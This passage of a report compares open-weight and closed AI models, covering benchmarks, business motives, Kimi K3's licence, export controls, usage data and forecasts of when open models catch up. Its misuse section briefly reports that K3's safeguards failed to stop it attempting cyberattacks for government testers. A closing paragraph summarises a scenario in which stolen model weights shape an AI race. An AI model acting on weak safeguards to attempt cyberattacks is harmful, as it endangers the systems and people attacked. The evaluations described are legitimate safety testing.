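Ergo is the only one of the five non-Chinese open models that comes close to Kimi overall, and their ranking depends on who wrote the test. Kimi leads on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison, while Ergo leads on all three of Amazon's hidden sets. Moonshot may have tuned Kimi to public tests. But Amazon drew the hidden tasks from its own businesses, and Ergo's developers know that kind of work better than Moonshot does, even if they didn't train Ergo on the tasks. Kimi does better in Raschka's series, which uses neither company's tests.

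The comparison leaves out OpenAI's older gpt-oss models and the Allen Institute's fully open OLMo. The institute is a non-profit and can't afford training runs on Amazon's scale.

Three of the table's five non-Chinese publishers are therefore very large companies that fund their models from other businesses. They can afford to lose money on a model for years, but they can also cancel it without endangering the company, as Meta considered doing with Behemoth.

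### Why companies give models away

Amazon has the clearest motive, because Ergo, which is free to download, brings customers to its machine-rental business and advertises its Trainium chips. Even the smallest version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*, so most customers will have to rent machines to run it. Amazon also sells Ergo as a service for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that a faster version running on Trainium chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the ordinary service.

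Nvidia has a similar reason to publish Nemotron. It optimised Nemotron 3 Ultra for NVFP4, its own 4-bit number format, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*. This gives companies that build on the model another reason to buy Nvidia chips, even if the model itself never earns anything.

Cloud companies also profit from open models they didn't train. eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models* reports that the additions to Amazon's model service included models from Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team. These sales give Amazon a lasting interest in open weights but less reason to train its own models, since it could sell access to others, such as Moonshot's Kimi, instead.

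Start-ups have no chips or cloud services to sell, so publishing mostly helps them reach users. A little-known company can get its model into thousands of businesses without a foreign sales force. Publishing probably helps with hiring too, because researchers like being able to show their work. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that publishers also benefit, more slowly, from outside research. Scientists everywhere used to experiment on Llama and now use Qwen, and what they learn can improve later models. He also expects wealthy countries that want their own AI to start from open models, because they have no other affordable way to build it.

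### What happens when others sell the model

A company that publishes a model's weights lets competitors sell the model, and they can charge less because they didn't pay to train it. BestHub, a technology site, reports that ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud sold cheap coding subscriptions that ran on open models, undercutting the start-ups that had hoped to make money serving those models themselves. MiniMax responded with a tighter licence for its M2.7 model, though personal coding and academic or non-profit research remain free.

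Moonshot tried two remedies with Kimi K3. First, it sold the model only through its own service for about eleven days before publishing the weights on 27 July. It used the same order for K3.1 Pro. Second, it wrote a new licence with four main parts.

The first is a general permission. Anyone may use, modify and distribute K3, as TechInformed summarises it.

The second restricts companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, whether or not it comes from K3, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The clause also covers derivative works, so a host can't avoid it by fine-tuning the model. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells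 models already exceeds it.

A third clause requires larger products to show Kimi's name. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 had only this condition, which applied to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue ($240 million a year). The new clause for hosts starts at a twelfth of that revenue and requires a contract instead of a displayed name.

The last part exempts internal use, meaning any use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its abilities available to outsiders. A bank of any size can run K3 for its own programmers without asking permission.

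Other developers can still study K3, and a small company can build a product on it. A large company that sells model services needs Moonshot's consent to release a modified K3 commercially. The terms for hosted versions can be stricter. Databricks, which offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the outputs to train a competing model. A customer who wants to do that would need to run the weights itself.

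The licence didn't prevent others from hosting K3. Willison found seven providers offering it on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. They may have agreed to share revenue with Moonshot, or a model with 2.8 trillion parameters may be too expensive to run for anyone to charge much less.

### Misuse

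A closed model's developer can block dangerous requests and close accounts. Once the weights are public, users can run the model without those controls. TechInformed reports that K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks when British and American government testers asked it to. But on ExploitBench, K3 failed to run code of its choice through any of the 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20.

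K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, is harder to dismiss. The American government was worried enough about Anthropic's models to restrict their export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The department later lifted the order. Anyone in the world could download K3.1 Pro less than five months after the order was issued.

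The argument for restricting open-weight models gets stronger as the models improve, so developers are most likely to face limits just as their models approach the frontier.

### Limits from China's government

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign use of their best models. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the proposals covered closed and open models, with simple licences for weaker ones and closer monitoring for stronger ones.

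Later that month, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi next turned to security and control, and argues that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance these with openness, although some observers thought Xi's statement had settled the matter.

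A draft rule followed on 16 October that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted and banned exports. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), it would restrict exports of a large model that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. The government would also restrict exports of models trained on what it classes as "important data", whatever their size, and ban exports of those trained on "core data".

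DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, is below the first two marks. Kimi K3 is above the second, and Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5 would be too. The third mark matters most for the future, because any Chinese model that matched the frontier would meet it.

For now, the restrictions are light. The commerce ministry told Xinhua, the state news agency, that companies publishing their models as open source would get automatic licences almost as soon as they reported the release. Technology that is already public is exempt, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports. Serving foreign customers from China through an app or programming interface needs no export licence. The draft therefore makes selling access simpler than publishing weights, but only slightly while licences are automatic.

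Early signs are consistent with this. Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish their models and license them abroad. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

The government has nevertheless given itself the means to be stricter. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that the government is making clear it can stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so. The draft export controls would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Any strong coding model can do some of both, so the government could use these controls to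 limit the release of such models.

### Limits from the American government

American policy has mostly focused on who uses Chinese models, since Washington can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one. The first American export controls on model weights, announced in January 2025 and since withdrawn, did not cover open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

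In 2026 officials repeatedly considered going further. A government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts dealings with American companies. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had held off to avoid friction with China. After Kimi K3 came out, officials discussed limits on government purchasing and public security warnings, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). By mid-October the government had neither listed the open-weight developers nor imposed a general ban, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou expects purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models instead.

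Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban would also be very hard to enforce against files that people have already copied. Moonshot's new licence makes enforcement easier in one respect. An American cloud company could host Kimi K2 without dealing with Moonshot, but it needs a contract to host K3, and an Entity List entry could block that contract. Moonshot therefore becomes more exposed to American sanctions as it tries to earn more from hosts.

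American restrictions would reduce what Chinese developers gain from publishing their models, but would not stop them from publishing. The restrictions would also give American companies such as Amazon and Nvidia a better market for their own open models.

### Revenue and the next training run

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025. Even if that doubled in 2026, Anthropic's would still be about 300 times as large.

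The difference in revenue matters most for large training runs. Renting the chips for one frontier run costs about $2 billion, which is about eleven days of revenue for Anthropic and 19 years of revenue for Z.ai at its 2025 level. At the same rental prices, pre-training Kimi K3 would cost between $20 million and $40 million, which a company of Z.ai's size could just about pay for from sales. So the open-weight start-ups can finance models like today's from modest revenue, but they need outside money for a frontier run.

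Investors have been willing to provide the money. Stan mentions reports that DeepSeek raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, ahead of a planned stock market listing. That would pay for the computing in seven frontier runs, if DeepSeek could get the chips and spent the money on nothing else. But investors on this scale will eventually want revenue, and the tighter licences from Moonshot and MiniMax suggest how start-ups may look for it. Start-ups seem more likely to delay releasing weights and charge for hosting than to stop publishing suddenly, because they still need the reach that publishing gives them.

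However, a developer's revenue is a poor measure of its model's quality. When other companies host an open model, they receive much of the money customers pay. Chip shortages also limit sales. According to a headline linked in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, Moonshot said demand for K3 was pushing its chips to the limit, so it could presumably have sold more with more chips.

### What usage shows

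OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model processes there. Several of the most popular models are Chinese. Epoch AI warns that this is misleading, since most Claude users probably don't use OpenRouter. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so it attracts people who compare prices, and its data leaves out large companies that have contracts for Claude.

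The figures are more useful for comparing open models with one another. Lambert finds that OpenRouter's data on open models largely agree with other measures of adoption, particularly on how American models compare with Chinese ones. The data also show that few models succeed. Lambert thinks only the best open models get any real use, and he expects this to push many small and mid-sized developers into niches or other businesses. That would leave the group with fewer independent publishers, even if the best open model kept improving.

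Token volumes outside OpenRouter are large. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But token prices vary widely. At Amazon's rates for Ergo, 40 trillion tokens would cost $1.2 million if they were all repeated input that the system had stored ($0.03 per million) and $120 million if they were all output. Two services with equal token counts could therefore differ a hundredfold in revenue. Agents that reread the same files all day mostly use the cheaper stored input.

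Rising use shows that open models have become good enough for paid work. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Rising use doesn't show whether open models are as good as the leading labs' models, because customers will choose the cheaper model once both can do the job.

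In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 89.0 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 84.4 on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks, and all 13 models scored between 78 and 91. This suggests that companies that need such work have little reason to pay extra for a frontier model. On Amazon's very long tasks, Claude scored more than three times as high as any open-weight model, so customers with that kind of work have good reason to pay more. Open models could therefore process most of the tokens while frontier developers keep most of the revenue.

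Usage also changes more slowly than capability. Lambert notes that companies often install an open model once, find that it works and never replace it, so today's token counts partly reflect which models were good enough a year ago.

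## Expert judgment and forecasts

Two well-known predictions from 2023 about whether outsiders could catch the leading labs contradicted each other, but both were partly right. A Google engineer wrote that open models would eventually overtake Google's and OpenAI's, and OpenAI's chief executive said that small teams had no hope.

### The memo and the remark

Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the engineer's leaked memo as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Fortune (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau, who had circulated the memo inside Google in early April.

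Sernau's argument began with Meta's LLaMA, whose weights had just leaked. Within weeks, outsiders were improving it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. An add-on cost about $100, and developers could stack several on one model. Sernau concluded that giant models were slowing Google down and that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He expected open models to overtake OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its stance.

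He was wrong about size. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter models he admired. He was also wrong about customers, who now pay Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year. Part of his evidence was people's ratings of chat answers. In one comparison, users preferred a $100 model called Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers had mostly learned its style.

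His claim that no company could keep a lasting advantage has held up better. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months. But other leading American labs ended these leads. Epoch AI also found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months, averaging seven.

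In India in June 2023, Sam Altman said, "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models," according to DailyAI, but added that it was his listeners' job to try anyway. On 5 February 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, he said people had taken the comment out of context. Storyboard18 reports that he still thought staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was expensive.

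The remark has held up as a claim about parity, since a frontier run now costs around $2 billion in rented chips. But its advice not to try was poor, because SK Telecom has since roughly matched DeepSeek-V3's training compute with a modest cluster. DeepSeek was never a small, poorly funded team, however, as its chips would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

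*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) fitted a straight line to the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The line reached zero on about 3 December. The piece, by the founder of the AI company Doubleword, is partly humorous.

Raschka measured the best open-weight model as 93 days behind on that day. He used another index from the same company, so this isn't an exact test of the line. But the major open-weight release closest to that date, Amazon's Ergo, came out two days earlier and was 175 days behind.

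Dborin had explained why the trend might not continue. He repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Coding accounted for much of the apparent convergence. Its lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown moderately. The coding lag had little further to fall, so it couldn't keep lowering the headline figure at the same rate.

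The forecast also depends on which dates are used. On the same index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the peak lag at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A line from that peak to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, reaches zero in September 2026. If the line instead ends at GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind in June, it reaches zero about six months later, in spring 2027.

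There is also no reason to expect the lag to shrink linearly. Followers save time by copying methods and training on stronger models' outputs, both of which require someone else to be ahead. The closer followers get, the less they have left to copy. If the lag shrank linearly, it would reach zero without slowing, and open-weight models would then have a growing lead.

### Other trend lines

The same problem affects more serious extrapolations. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), fitted trends to two indices just after Kimi K3 came out. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on the ECI. The analyst prefers the ECI because coding and agent tasks make up 58% of the Intelligence Index.

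In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, in summer 2027.

That date is very sensitive to the rate assumed for closed models. scaling01 gives a doubling time of about four months for AI models in software engineering. If that figure replaces Mozilla's 5.5 months, catching up would take about ten years.

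| Trend | Followers | When they draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, Dborin | Open-weight | December 2026 |
| Average of 18 benchmarks, Dborin | Open-weight | Never |
| Intelligence Index, scaling01 | Chinese | Late 2027 |
| ECI, scaling01 | Chinese | Never |
| Task length, from Mozilla's figures | Open-weight | Summer 2027 |

scaling01's trends also give a forward-looking lag. Kimi K3 was at the level American models had reached about five months earlier. But the analyst expected Chinese models to need 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected users in April 2026, or about eight and a half on Moonshot's own trend. The forward-looking lag is longer because the frontier had recently jumped.

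### What informed people expect

Lambert thinks the most likely future "by far" is one in which open models stay six to nine months behind the best closed models. He argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so the level open models must reach keeps rising. He thinks open models could win only through a fundamental change, such as a way to combine separately trained expert models or a hundredfold fall in training costs. He thinks such a discovery is most likely to come from China, because its labs build so openly on one another's work.

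In mid-2026 he wrote in Interconnects that he would have expected the closed models' lead to grow, given the difference in compute. He now puts more weight on the advantage closed labs get from their users. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his bets, he expects products such as Claude Code to give these labs feedback from real work, which they can use for reinforcement learning. Open-weight developers can't easily get the same data because other companies often run their models.

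His range matches the lags on hidden tests better than those on public indices, which put the best open models closer to the frontier.

Tang Jie of Z.ai was more pessimistic, saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Epoch AI's Anson Ho quoted him in April 2026 while discussing export controls and the scale of American data centres. The evidence since then is mixed. On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2's lag in June was longer than DeepSeek V4 Pro's in April. CAISI estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than for V4 Pro, but used different tests for the two models. Z.ai's trouble with GLM-5.5 in November is consistent with Tang's worry. DeepSeek and Moonshot also describe their models as behind the frontier, but they are assessing finished models rather than making forecasts.

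Cloutier and colleagues expect other developers to catch up faster. They describe a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead with a research advance, and other developers then work out what it did and reproduce it. They argue that nothing stays secret forever, so only the length of the delay is uncertain. If the catch-up time halved again from 4.8 months, the next cycle would take about 2.4 months. But repeated halving never reaches zero, and each cycle begins with the leader jumping ahead. Even this optimistic view therefore better supports other developers matching the leader after a delay than staying level with it.

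### Forecasting tournaments and markets

Forecasting sites have quantified these expectations since 2023. On Metaculus, 136 people answered a question from dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) about Chinese models' chances on the Arena leaderboard drew 88 forecasters. Good Judgment Open asked which organisation would lead the Arena in November 2025.

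Several other forecasts are still open. Orrery tracks prices on the betting site Polymarket, where a price of 8 cents implies about an 8% chance. The forecasting group Sentinel estimated when a Chinese model would score 160 on the ECI, roughly the level of Claude Fable 5. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), which appears to be machine-written, covers 2027.

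| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier AI lab in China before 2026 | 83% (question opened May 2023) | Yes, May 2024 | dschwarz and will_aldred |
| A Chinese model in the Arena's overall top three within a year of October 2024 | 30% | Yes, 23 January 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
| First on the Arena on 14 November 2025: anyone but Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI | 0% | No, Google led | Good Judgment Open |
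| A Chinese company's model first on the Arena's text board at any point by 31 December 2026 | 8% (May 2026) | Open | Orrery |
| A Chinese model with an ECI of at least 160 by March 2027 | 73% (mid-2026) | Open | Sentinel |
| An open-weight model alone at the top of a major index on at least 25% of days in 2027 | 13% (mid-2026) | Open | FutureSearch |

The forecasts of 8% and 73% are compatible because they concern different achievements. A Chinese model that scores 160 by March 2027 will have matched a level that Anthropic reached publicly in June 2026, which is delayed matching within nine months. Leading the Arena requires beating every rival's newest model at the same moment. The betting odds are also rough evidence, since few people trade in these markets. A similar bet with a deadline of 30 June stood at 2% in May, with only about $20,000 available to trade, according to Orrery's *Will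 a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*

FutureSearch gives an open-weight model a 35–45% chance of leading a broad index at some point in 2027. Its forecast implies that roughly one in three such leads would add up to the required 91 days. The median lead has lasted only about seven weeks.

Forecasting crowds have underestimated developers outside the leading labs at least once. DeepSeek-R1 reached third place on the Arena less than four months after RAND's question opened, an outcome the crowd had given a 30% chance. This single case is weak evidence of bad judgement, though, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

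Sentinel's record is better. In April 2026, its forecasters' average date for an open model with Mythos-level capabilities was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks and had passed Fable 5 in Raschka's series. If those results count as Mythos-level, the average forecast was only six weeks too late. One forecaster had warned that a chip shortage could stop the trend.

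Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on who judges it. In 2025, the annual *State of AI Report* predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-led frontier on a major leaderboard. The report's essay *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said that a win on a narrow subtask would not count. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came first on the Arena's leaderboard for building web pages. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) noted that this was a lead on one task only but still graded the prediction a hit, although it was a miss by the essay's standard.

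### AI that speeds up AI research

All the trend lines assume that leaders and followers will keep improving at roughly their past rates. That assumption could fail if AI systems do part of the research. Frontier developers have the strongest models, can use them before release and have more compute to run them. Ho thinks this could widen the gap. In April 2026, Ho judged the gains from AI help with research noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

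The lag formula suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose everyone's compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold. If AI doubled the speed of the leader's efficiency research but didn't speed up followers' research at all, the leader would make about 1.6 years of ordinary progress each year. The forward-looking lag would then grow by about seven months a year.

OpenAI published some of the best evidence on this in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

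These figures don't measure how much agents speed up OpenAI's research. Even if agents instantly did 46% of all the work, research would go less than twice as fast, because the other 54% would take as long as before. The real gain is probably smaller, because people must check the results and experiments still take time to run.

Inventing a method seems much harder for AI than carrying out a task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task. So AI probably speeds up engineering for frontier developers, but there is little sign yet that it gives them new ideas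 that other developers lack.

Rivals can also get much of the same help. They can rent the leaders' public models. According to a reader's comment on Sentinel's blog, Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent rented models from OpenAI and Google. Rivals can also run open-weight models on their own chips. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 level with Claude Fable 5 at optimising low-level chip code, a skill that makes experiments cheaper to run.

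Followers that rent models from the leading labs work with older tools than the labs' own employees do. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the public got Fable 5 in June, about three and a half months later. At the rate of improvement OpenAI reports, agents that old would complete about a third of the two-to-four-hour tasks instead of 46%.

Cost is a larger obstacle. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Z.ai's 2025 revenue would have paid for that much AI use by 175 researchers. As coding gets faster, chips for experiments also become the next bottleneck, and developers outside the leading labs are already short of them.

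Unreleased models could also make the actual gap larger than the gap between released models. In July 2026, the analyst scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up only because American labs were holding back their strongest models. The analyst wrote that nobody would be talking about catching up if Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on about 1 September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched its score in Raschka's series 64 days later.

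*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, imagines a much stronger version of this feedback. The fictional American leader, OpenBrain, uses its own models to speed up its research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has less compute and stays in the race largely because Chinese spies steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. In the scenario, the lag therefore depends heavily on the leading lab's security, a factor that no trend line includes. State of AI Report has an open forecast that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model before its 2027 edition.
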